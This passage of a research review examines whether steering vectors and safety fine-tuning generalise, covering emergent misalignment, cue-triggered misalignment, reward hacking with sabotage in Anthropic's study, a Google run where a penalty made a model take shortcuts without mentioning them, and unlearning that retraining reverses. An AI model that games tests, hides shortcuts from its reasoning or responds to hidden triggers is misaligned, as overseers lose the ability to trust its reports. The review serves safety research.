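Tan and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions. They cite earlier findings that a model's choice of letter generally agrees with its written answers, but a small 2026 experiment shows that the two can disagree. A researcher took a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a copy fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and computed the average difference between their activations on the same medical prompts. Adding this direction to the original model reduced its average preference for safe over unsafe multiple-choice answers from +25.1 to −0.2 logits. Adding a random direction of the same size reduced it only to +19.9.

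When the steered model had to write its answers, 9 out of 15 were still safe, 4 were borderline and 2 were unsafe. Without steering, 14 had been safe and none unsafe. The random direction left 12 safe and 1 unsafe, so the real direction produced just one more unsafe answer than the random one. A margin near zero means that the model is nearly undecided between good and bad advice, but one would still expect more than 2 unsafe answers in 15. The experiment shows that a large change in logits need not produce a similar change in what the model writes, but with one model, one random seed and 15 questions, it can't show how often this happens.

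Some studies avoid the change of format by building new vectors from written answers. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports that the average difference works best on most datasets for both multiple-choice questions and written answers. The written-answer vectors came from questions followed by written responses, so the study compares ways of building vectors and doesn't test whether a multiple-choice vector transfers. With written answers, researchers must also choose where to read the activations. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers the point just before the answer, its last token and the average over the whole answer. Raj tested the transfer from multiple choice to written answers for flattery, refusal and hallucination, and found it uneven.

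Vectors built from written text can also lose their effect when the task changes. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built 36 vectors for writing styles from short questions, such as one about the benefits of exercise, and applied them to summaries and emails. Several styles became much weaker, including addressing the reader as "you" and using headings, but the tweet style became stronger. The researchers used a different AI judge and scoring scale for the new tasks, which may explain part of the change.

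Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found broader transfer in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models questions containing a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a note apparently from the grading system, and steered the models to mention the hint in their reasoning. This worked reliably only in the largest of three models, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. In that model, a vector built with one kind of hint worked about as well on a second kind as a vector built with the second kind. The same was true across three sets of questions. A vector trained towards a general resolution to consider hints had similar effects without naming any particular hint, so the wording of the original hints can't explain the result.

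The effect still varied between sets of questions. The model's reasoning mentioned the professor's opinion 26 percentage points more often on one set and 6 points more often on another. On the first set, the model chose the suggested answer about as often as before, but the share of those cases in which it didn't mention the hint fell from 31 to 5 per cent. This is the intended effect, but it doesn't establish that the model now reports what determined its answer. The model mentioned the hint in 89 per cent of cases and followed it in only 35 per cent, so the vector may just make it discuss whatever hints are present.

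### Harmful requests from new sources

For safety, the main worry is that a vector might respond to the phrasing typical of one collection of harmful requests. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, tested this with prompts from eleven public collections. They built vectors from seven collections and tested them on unused prompts from the same seven (HeldOut2K) and on prompts from the other four (OOD2K). They removed near-duplicates so that even HeldOut2K would test the vectors on new sentences.

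They built a separate vector for each of 20 safety principles, such as privacy and preventing physical harm. Each vector points from the average activation on examples judged unsafe to the average on examples judged safe. During a run, they add a vector only if the current activation is closer to that vector's unsafe average than to its safe average. The edit therefore depends on the input, as it does when Lee and colleagues use a second vector to check the prompt. The table gives the number of unsafe reasoning traces and final answers before and after steering, for about 2,000 prompts in each set.

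| Test set and model | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeldOut2K, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 551 | 390 | 587 | 489 |
| HeldOut2K, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 354 | 197 | 360 | 203 |
| HeldOut2K, MiMo 7B | 237 | 54 | 212 | 161 |
| OOD2K, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 336 | 158 | 425 | 342 |
| OOD2K, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 598 | 370 | 632 | 348 |
| OOD2K, MiMo 7B | 322 | 120 | 314 | 163 |

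The steering vectors reduced the number of unsafe answers by 17 to 44 per cent on the seven collections they were built from and by 20 to 48 per cent on four new ones. The vectors evidently don't depend on the style of the original seven. But all eleven collections contain harmful or adversarial requests in English, so the task was the same throughout. The same AI judges, using the same scoring rules, also labelled the data for building the vectors and scored the results. If the vectors had captured a style that the judges consider safe, they would do well on both the original and the new collections.

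In further tests on the two DeepSeek models, the researchers got the best results by editing the last layer once, before the model began to write. Little processing remains after that edit, so it may work largely by changing the model's opening words, which could help on prompts from any source. Adding all 20 vectors to every prompt was much less effective. In the smaller model, it reduced the rate of unsafe outputs by 5 percentage points, compared with 45 when the vectors depended on the prompt. All the rates in these tests are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests a sample of only about 20 prompts.

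### What else changes

A vector could make a model safer on new prompts by making it refuse or fail at everything, so Li and colleagues also measured general ability. The larger DeepSeek model kept 97.7 per cent of its average accuracy on three benchmarks, and the MiMo model lost more. These benchmarks don't measure whether a steered model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

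Raj chose the settings with the strongest effect whose estimated loss of ability on three benchmarks stayed within a set limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new data. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7 per cent did, and with 5 points, 76.8 per cent. The low figure for the 1-point limit doesn't necessarily mean that most vectors cause real damage, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. With at most 1,500 questions per benchmark, sampling error alone could take up much of that 1 point. But some settings that passed still reduced abilities outside the three benchmarks.

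General ability is also the easiest thing to preserve, because it has little to do with the behaviour being steered. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five methods to steer four models to stop refusing harmless requests. They tested the models' general ability and whether they still refused harmful requests, both when stated plainly and when framed adversarially. Steering reduced needless refusals, and for most methods this carried over to a second collection of requests. The models mostly kept their general ability and their refusals of plainly harmful requests, but all four became less safe on adversarially framed ones.

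Including harmful requests with refusals among the examples used to build the vectors didn't prevent this. Goyal and Daumé found that adversarial framing makes a harmful request's activations more like those of a harmless one, which is probably why a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests also increases compliance with adversarially framed harmful ones. They found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied text over their own memory. The models still answered well without a text, but an irrelevant one misled them more easily. In both cases, the side effect appeared only when the specificity test inputs were unlike those used to build the vector.

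Vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal can also affect safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness. Some vectors made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests and others made them less likely, and the meaning of the trait predicted this poorly. In all but the smallest model, a better predictor was how far the vector pointed along or against the direction that controls refusal. Removing this overlap from the vectors reduced their effect on compliance.

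Li and Kasneci (2026) later found the remedy unreliable in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, probably because refusal depends on several directions. They instead trained a new direction to remove from each vector, so that the model would again refuse harmful requests and keep the intended effect without refusing more requests needlessly. For three behaviours that are unusually easy to steer, this restored most of the lost safety and kept most of the effect on written answers. It also worked on kinds of adversarial prompt that they hadn't used in training. The original vectors had therefore combined the intended trait with a change in refusal that the trait didn't require. In some cases, the corrected vectors left the models safer than they had been without steering, so the procedure may also add some caution.

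## Does safety training change a disposition or only the cases it was trained on?

Developers give models most of their dispositions by fine-tuning the weights, not by adding steering vectors. They train on examples of refusing a harmful request or solving a task honestly, and hope the model will behave the same way in situations the examples don't cover, but this is hard to predict. Narrow training sometimes changes a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and safety training sometimes changes it only in conversations like those it was trained on.

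### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to write insecure code changed its answers to questions unrelated to code. In their training data, a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

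The test questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", differed from the training data in topic, template and task format, so a simple link between coding requests and flawed code can't explain the answers. Models trained on either of two control datasets did not become misaligned. The first dataset paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Because the assistant's outputs in the second dataset were identical to the original ones, the difference must come from the context. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code causes misalignment only when the request gives no innocent explanation for it.

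Even so, the general change was stronger when prompts resembled coding tasks. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), such prompts raised the share of misaligned answers from 20 to 65 per cent.

### When one vector is enough

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer a simple account of how narrow training can have broad effects. They studied LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$:

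$$W'x=Wx+BAx$$

If $BAx$ points in nearly the same direction $v$ for every activation $x$, the fine-tuning amounts to adding a steering vector whose strength can vary from token to token.

Researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on several tasks that test whether a model draws conclusions its training examples never state. In one, the model is trained to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, without being told which option is risky. It must later identify its own attitude to risk. In another, it learns the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and must then name the city and answer questions about it. A third gives inputs and outputs of a code-named function, such as $3x+2$, and asks the model to describe the function in words.

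Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer and compared the vectors that LoRA added at 40 tokens. Half the tokens came from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of vectors lay along the same line, although the adapter could have used 64 independent directions. For a model trained to avoid risk, the words most associated with this direction included "cautious" and words for "lowering" in several languages. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on all three tasks.

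They suggest that the model already has a representation of caution, or of the city, which it uses for many purposes, and that training moves its activations towards that representation. This would explain why the consequences follow without further training. But the vectors trained for the functions bore little resemblance to the difference between the model's activations for the function and for its code name. Training from different random starting points also produced quite different vectors. Several directions can evidently lead to the same conclusions, so a vector's success doesn't show that it is the model's own representation of the concept.

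A further task shows that a single vector need not produce a uniform disposition. Wang and colleagues trained the model to take risks only when a trigger was present. A constant vector, added to the last token of every prompt, achieved this with nearly 100 per cent accuracy on new examples of the same kind. It seems to work by changing the last token's attention so that it attends to the trigger if there is one. The effect disappeared when the researchers restored the original attention queries, which determine what a token attends to. Neither this model nor the one trained with LoRA could report that it had a trigger, although both had learned the behaviour.

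### Blocking a concept during training

If researchers can identify the directions along which a broad change occurs, they can try to block those directions during training. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced a method for this, CAFT, which leaves the training data unchanged.

1. Break the model's activations down into components, for example with a sparse autoencoder.
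2. Have people examine the text that activates each component and select those that represent something unwanted.
3. Fine-tune on the original data, but remove the selected directions from the activations on every training run.
4. Stop removing them once training is over, and use the fine-tuned model normally.

If the columns of $Q$ are the selected directions, made perpendicular and scaled to length 1, the removal already described for a single direction becomes

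$$h'=(I-QQ^\top)h$$

The gradient of the training loss $L$ then passes back through the same projection:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=(I-QQ^\top)\frac{\partial L}{\partial h'}$$

The vector $h'$ has no component along the blocked directions, so training doesn't push earlier layers to move the state that way. For the same reason, a matrix applied directly to $h'$ can't learn to respond to those directions. But the block is local, so a later layer could write the same concept into the state again.

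Models trained on insecure code in this way still learned to write it but gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an approximately tenfold reduction in the two models tested, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. The directions are available again after training, so the weights must have learned the task without learning to rely on them. This suggests that the broad change wasn't necessary for writing insecure code.

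Removing directions might also help simply by restricting what the model can learn. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) includes a control for this with a related method. Blocking components related to artefacts in the data improved the predictions of ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, but blocking the same number of components related to mortality made them worse. The choice of concept therefore mattered, and a similar comparison is equally important for emergent misalignment.

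CAFT was less effective against the traces that narrow training leaves in activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports only a modest reduction after blocking five directions taken from those traces, and a substantial bias remained in every model. These directions were calculated automatically instead of selected by a person, which may have made them a poorer target. But selecting directions by hand requires training a sparse autoencoder for each model and interpreting its components.

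### Safe in chat but not with tools

Safety training can also fail to generalize. In November 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers intended. They used reinforcement learning to train a model in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where it could pass the tests by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in ways the environments had never rewarded, including attempts at sabotage.

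The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, using human preferences about its responses to chat-like prompts. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but in the worst case 70 per cent of the original misalignment remained on agentic tasks, where the model uses tools over many steps. Anyone who had tested only new chat questions would have concluded that the training had worked.

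Three remedies helped. The first was to stop the model from learning to cheat. The second was to make the safety training more varied, and its success suggests that the narrow range of the original prompts was part of the problem. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that learning to cheat doesn't also teach it to be the kind of model that breaks rules. Misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent when the model was trained with this prompt and tested with ordinary ones, and Anthropic began using the technique for its production models.

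The details of inoculation prompting matter. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead inserted the permission into finished transcripts and trained on those, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarded it for cheating on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, for instance by ending the program before any test could run. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment either, and whatever the model had learned from them about reward hacking didn't affect what it learned from cheating.

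Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found a similar gap between formats when they trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with a judge that scored answers against the constitution. After training, the model was less likely to game single-turn tasks such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts words like "grateful". On programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, it cheated about as often as before. Training on two of the three versions of the constitution also made the model somewhat more likely to take harmful actions in simulated agentic situations. A general failure to learn can't explain the gap, because the model thoroughly learned other parts of the constitution, including an arbitrary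 preference for certain cheeses.

### When the training context returns

Dubiński and colleagues looked for hidden misalignment more directly, by adding features of the harmful training data to ordinary test questions. They studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and giving the harmful behaviour an acceptable reason during training. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The first row is for a single question, and the others are averages over eight.

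| Remedy and model | Cue added to the test | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% harmless recipes, 20% poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0 | 8.7 |
| 80% harmless chats, 20% insecure code, GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 80% harmless chats, 20% insecure code, GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 10,000 harmless chats after insecure code, GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | near 0 | 0.41 |
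| Insecure code requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 | Answer as class material | near 0 | 7.1 |
| Inoculation prompt, Hitler persona, GPT-4.1 | The inoculation prompt | 6 | 13 |

When the cue appeared, the models' misalignment extended beyond the harmful behaviour they were trained on. For example, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned advice about making money in the maritime industry. The broad disposition was still there, but it now depended on the subject. The cues alone can't explain the results with code, because GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers to the prompts asking for a Python string, and GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost none when asked for class material.

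The training data made this outcome possible. If every harmful example involves code and every harmless one is an ordinary chat, a model can fit them all by behaving badly only around code. Adding more ordinary chats strengthens good behaviour in chats but doesn't train the model to behave well around code. GPT-4o's misalignment in ordinary tests stayed below 0.4 per cent even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code.

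The remedies differ considerably in how much misaligned behavior they leave. After training on 10,000 harmless chats, the model gave a misaligned answer to the cue only about once in 250 responses, so this training had removed most of the disposition rather than just hiding it. The larger figures for mixed data are more worrying, because developers often combine data from many sources and may not know what cue a few bad examples share.

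Inoculation prompting also produced strange triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that match Hitler's biography, with and without the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The model trained without the instruction said its name was Hitler in 31 per cent of tests that used the training format. When trained with the instruction and tested with no system prompt, the model almost never said this in nine of ten training runs, but restoring the instruction brought the rate close to 100 per cent. In some cases the persona also returned under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", or under instructions that shared only a few words with the original. The model responded to the wording more than the meaning, just as models with an edited fact often write the new answer after "is not".

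Two changes that made the experiments more like Anthropic's reinforcement learning reduced conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to answer trivia questions wrongly and then tested them with the inoculation prompt. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6 per cent after training on another model's. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1 per cent of the time when its training data included written reasoning, compared with 18.4 per cent in the earlier test without it. These were small fine-tuning experiments, so they can't show how much conditional misalignment remains after full reinforcement learning.

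Another remedy, stopping the harmful training early, also succeeds or fails depending on the test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that an early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 held up under adversarial prompts about as well as a version trained on secure code, but an early-stopped Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version.

### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

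Google described a different kind of local success in October 2026. A penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts had also accidentally applied to its written reasoning.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

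Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,260. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 112 to about 459, and openly discussed ones would have fallen by about a tenth, from 888 to about 801. The 61 per cent fall in the use of hacking terms would greatly exaggerate the fall in openly discussed shortcuts. The model may have discussed these shortcuts more briefly or in different words.

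In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the drop probably came from the penalty and not from further training in general. The penalty made the model write less about shortcuts without making it less inclined to take them. A test based on intentions to cheat in the model's reasoning would have shown this as an improvement, even on new tasks.

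### Predicting which values will change together

Developers would like to know before training how far a change will spread. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested whether a model's activations can help predict this. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, and trained four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families separately on individual values. Their main comparison covers 49 of these values and two training methods, one using pairs of better and worse responses and the other using written examples.

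They tested each trained model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let $a$ be the model's score for following a value before training and $a'$ its score afterwards. The effect of training on value $v_1$ on the model's adherence to value $v_2$ is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

where both scores are for $v_2$. If training a model to be honest raises its score for fairness from 0.4 to 0.7, it has closed half of the remaining gap and $G$ is 0.5. A drop from 0.4 to 0.2 gives −0.5.

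Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects from the models before training. For each value, they ran the model on responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it, and derived a vector from the difference in activations. They expected training on one value to have the most positive effect on values with similar vectors. Predictions from the best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for predictions from written descriptions of the values. Two values with similar descriptions therefore need not change together. Similarly, the meaning of a trait was a poor guide to whether steering towards it would weaken refusal.

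No measure of similarity could have predicted the effects perfectly, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect fairness more than the reverse. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits the correlation to about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 is far higher than the correlation for the descriptions, but it leaves much of the predictable variation unexplained.

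They also trained Qwen3 8B on 64 sets of six values each. Models trained on sets whose values had more similar vectors kept to those values more consistently after the researchers added a message to the conversation that violated them (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions did not correlate significantly with this consistency (0.12).

The scenarios show that training on one value does change others, so it rarely edits just one disposition. But the same procedure generated all the scenarios, and in each one the model chooses between two actions. They test whether the effects of training spread from one value to another, not whether they spread from chat to agentic work, where Anthropic's safety training had failed. A value's vector might predict the first kind of spread well but not help predict the second.

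### Bringing back what training removed

Further training can also reveal a disposition that a remedy has hidden. One defence against emergent misalignment penalises the model for drifting from its original outputs during fine-tuning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites work by Soligo and others in which this penalty suppressed the misalignment, but it spread again after a little training without the penalty.

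Research on unlearning uses the same idea to test whether a model has lost knowledge. Unlearning means training a model so that it can no longer answer questions on some subject, such as making biological weapons. A model that fails those questions may have lost the information, or it may still have it but have learned not to produce it. Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish these possibilities in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024).

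1. Apply an unlearning method to a collection of facts until the model no longer answers questions about them well.
2. Divide the facts into two groups, chosen so that nobody could work out the second group from the first.
3. Fine-tune the model on the first group only.
4. Test it on the second group.

For facts that models had learned in pretraining, fine-tuning on the first group recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had on the second group before unlearning. The fine-tuning data contained none of the second group's answers, so the models must have kept them through unlearning. The shared mask that restored original answers after ROME edits supports the same conclusion about edited facts.

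Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looked more durable when the model had learned the facts in fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Invented facts are useful in ripple-effect tests because their consequences are clear, but in unlearning tests they can make a method look better than it is.

More durable removal seems to require rebuilding the model or never teaching it the information. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) begins with an idealised case, in which a model is trained to imitate another that was never trained on the unwanted data, but a short period of fine-tuning restored the unwanted ability. Training a new, randomly initialised network on the outputs of an unlearned model worked much better, because the new network learned the behaviour without starting from the old weights. A variant that needs less computation starts from a copy of the unlearned model with its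 weights partly scrambled by noise. At its strongest setting, on synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, it matched the durability of a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models protected only after pretraining.

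In that test the attacker trains on the dangerous subject itself, so any ability that appears could be newly learned rather than recovered. The fairest comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model learns the subject no faster than that model does, there is little reason to think it had retained the knowledge. Deeb and Roger's design avoids the problem by testing only facts that the retraining couldn't have taught. A low score is less conclusive than a high one, though, because a different kind of retraining might still recover the facts.

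## How should the test be set up, and how much does a result prove?

Interchange interventions, ripple-effect tests and generalisation checks on safety interventions differ in where the correct answers come from and how those answers can leak into the edit. Leakage means the test reuses something the researcher used to make the edit, so even an edit to a surface cue would pass.

| | Interchange interventions | Ripple-effect tests | Generalisation checks on safety interventions |
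|---|---|---|---|
| What is edited | Part of the activations during one run | Weights, to change one fact | Weights or activations, to change a disposition |
| What is unseen | Input pairs with new sentences, names, templates or answer formats | Facts that follow from the edited one | Requests from new sources, new task formats, new situations |
| Right answer | What the hypothesised algorithm gives after the same swap | What follows from the new fact and the model's other knowledge | Behaviour that fits the disposition, usually as another model judges it |
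| Leakage | Names or answers shared by the fitting and test pairs | Consequences that the editor also wrote in, or that the training documents mention | One generator for training and test prompts, or one judge for both |
| What it misses | Links that the swap creates and the model never uses | Whether the model could draw the inference from any fact | Behaviour that returns with a cue nobody tried |

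### From a claim to a set of inputs

The same procedure works for all three.

1. Write down what the edit should have changed, and any simpler changes that would look the same on the edit's own inputs.
2. Find inputs on which these accounts disagree, and record each prediction before running the model.
3. Divide the inputs before fitting anything, and divide them by whatever a rival could memorise. If an alignment map could memorise names, no name should appear on both sides. Use a third set to choose the layer and strength.
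4. Choose controls, and say which rival each one is meant to rule out.
5. Report results separately for each type of novelty, with the number of facts or names behind each figure.

For the Darrieux edit, one rival explanation is that the model now outputs "English" after her name, and another is that it does so after the phrase "mother tongue". The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming the unedited model knows the films.

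| Prompt | Concept changed | Cue is the name | Cue is the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | English | English | English |
| As a small child, Danielle Darrieux spoke | English | English | French |
| The mother tongue of Montesquieu is | French | French | English |
| The mother tongue of the lead actress in *The Earrings of Madame de…* is | English | French | English |
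| *Mayerling*, starring Danielle Darrieux, is a film in | French | English | French |

Each of the last four prompts tests only one of these explanations. A third possibility is that the edit works only when the name and the phrase appear together. Such an edit would still give the right answers about Montesquieu and *Mayerling*, and only the second and fourth prompts would reveal the problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny network to show why extra tests of this kind help. The network copies its input into two variables, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Disabling one of them doesn't change the output, so the output could depend on only $A$, only $B$, or both. Simplicity can't decide between $A$ and $B$, because they are interchangeable. But setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that only $B$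 matters, and the same test on $B$ rules out $A$ alone. If several explanations still fit after every test, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

The last step of the procedure matters because pooled scores hide failures. In an invented example, an edit passes 95 per cent of 800 paraphrases but only 10 per cent of 200 questions about consequences. Its overall score is 78 per cent, even though it fails most of the questions about consequences.

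### Controls

Running a method on an untrained network shows what it can produce when there is no learned mechanism to find. Sutter and colleagues used this control and found that their flexible maps could score 100 per cent on models that couldn't do the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same control to probes that predict from BERT's activations whether a film review is positive. In every layer, the probe did much better than guessing, but its accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

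A fully random network also lacks the information in the trained word vectors, so randomising only part of the network is sometimes a more informative control. For a probe that predicts the coordinates of places, the same paper kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers. The probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates from the word vectors alone, and about 38 per cent after they had passed through the random layers. Only the amount by which the trained model exceeds 38 per cent is evidence that its layers compute anything about location.

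For a fact edit, an arbitrary target that no concept would support is a better control than an untrained network, which has no facts to change. One example of such a target is the attempt to make the carry change a sum by 7.

Repeating the edit with a random subspace of equal rank tests whether any edit of that size would have worked. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama 3 8B prompts containing examples of one relation, such as countries and their capitals. They copied a subspace from a run on a different relation, to make the model answer as if the examples had shown that relation. The model did so in 58.8 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent for a random subspace of the same size, 3.3 per cent for a subspace from an unrelated task, and 2.5 per cent without any intervention.

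The gap is large, but the random control is weaker than it looks because swapping a random subspace changes the state very little. The subspace had about 70 of the state's 4,096 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size contains, on average, under 2 per cent of the squared difference between two states. A stricter control would also match the size of the change. Tang and colleagues did this in a separate experiment by adding equal amounts of noise inside and outside the subspace. When the noise was about twice the length of the activation, noise inside the subspace reduced accuracy to a little over 20 per cent, while noise outside left it at roughly two-thirds.

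Neither control rules out a subspace that simply writes the answer to the output. Tang and colleagues find their subspace in two ways, one of which uses the output layer's scoring vectors for the correct answers, and they intervene at layer 30 of 32. Testing on answers that weren't used to find the subspace would address this. Fitting the same method to shuffled answers would be another useful control, because a random subspace isn't trained and so can't show what fitting alone achieves.

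One random draw is not enough to judge chance. With $B$ random controls, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as the edit}}{B+1}$$

Even if the edit beats every control, $p$ can't fall below 0.048 with 20 draws or 0.0099 with 100. The same formula works with untrained networks.

Testing the unedited model shows which answers the edit changed and which questions the model already could not answer, a problem that is obvious with multi-step questions. The researcher should give both models the same questions and analyse the difference in their scores on each one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because some questions are hard for both models, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation. If the two sets of scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5,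 pairing them by question halves the variance of the estimated difference.

### Inputs that should not change

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that specificity tests need a comparison with the unedited model even more. The usual tests compare the edited model with an answer key. On 2,000 specificity questions from ZsRE, the unedited Llama 3 agreed with the key only about a third of the time. Even when it agreed, it reproduced the key's exact wording in only 0.5 per cent of cases. A test that requires exact wording rejects "MIT" when the key has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

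A looser test gives the model the start of the key's answer and checks whether it predicts each next token. On this test, the unedited model got 37.6 per cent of tokens right on questions where it disagreed with the key. After "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are easy to guess whatever the question was.

CounterFact's neighbourhood score is too lenient because it only compares the old answer with the new one. To measure how much it misses, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 at once and varied how much weight the edit calculation gives to preserving other knowledge. They compared the neighbourhood score with their own measure, the share of questions on which the edited and unedited models have the same most likely next token.

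| Weight on preserving other knowledge | Old answer still ahead (%) | Same most likely token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 |

At the usual setting, the neighbourhood score falls by less than two points, even though the most likely token has changed on almost a quarter of the questions. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between editing methods. Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on two datasets. When they used the usual specificity scores, the rankings on the two datasets were almost unrelated (average rank correlation 0.10). When they used measures of change from the unedited model, the rankings were much more consistent (0.82).

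A measure of change is to be expected to respond to a setting that limits change, so the table is better evidence that the old score is insensitive than that the new measure is valid. The new measure also uses only the first token after the question and counts harmless changes. On ZsRE, exact matches with the answer key rose from 0.2 per cent before the edits to 5.1 per cent after them, probably because the edits had taught the model to answer more briefly. The new measure would count that as damage. It is best used to find questions on which something changed, and researchers then need to check whether the meaning changed too. Before using it, they must also remove any questions whose answers ought to follow from the edit.

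### Tests of the tests

Nobody knows the true structure of a language model, so nobody can say how often a test approves a wrong explanation. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* by using ten simulated systems whose structure they know, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and an early microprocessor. They tried more than thirty measures on correct and deliberately broken explanations. Measures based on interventions were the most reliable, but one of these, IIA, detected only two of six failures they had planted in small systems.

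One failure that IIA missed is a wrong intermediate variable. The system doubles its input and adds 3. The false explanation is that it triples the input, takes two thirds of the result and adds 3. If the source input is 4, copying the intermediate value gives 11 in both cases, so IIA doesn't detect the error. Setting the intermediate value to 6 by hand exposes the difference, because the system then outputs 9 and the explanation predicts 7. One could argue that the explanation uses the same variable in different units, in which case missing the failure does little harm.

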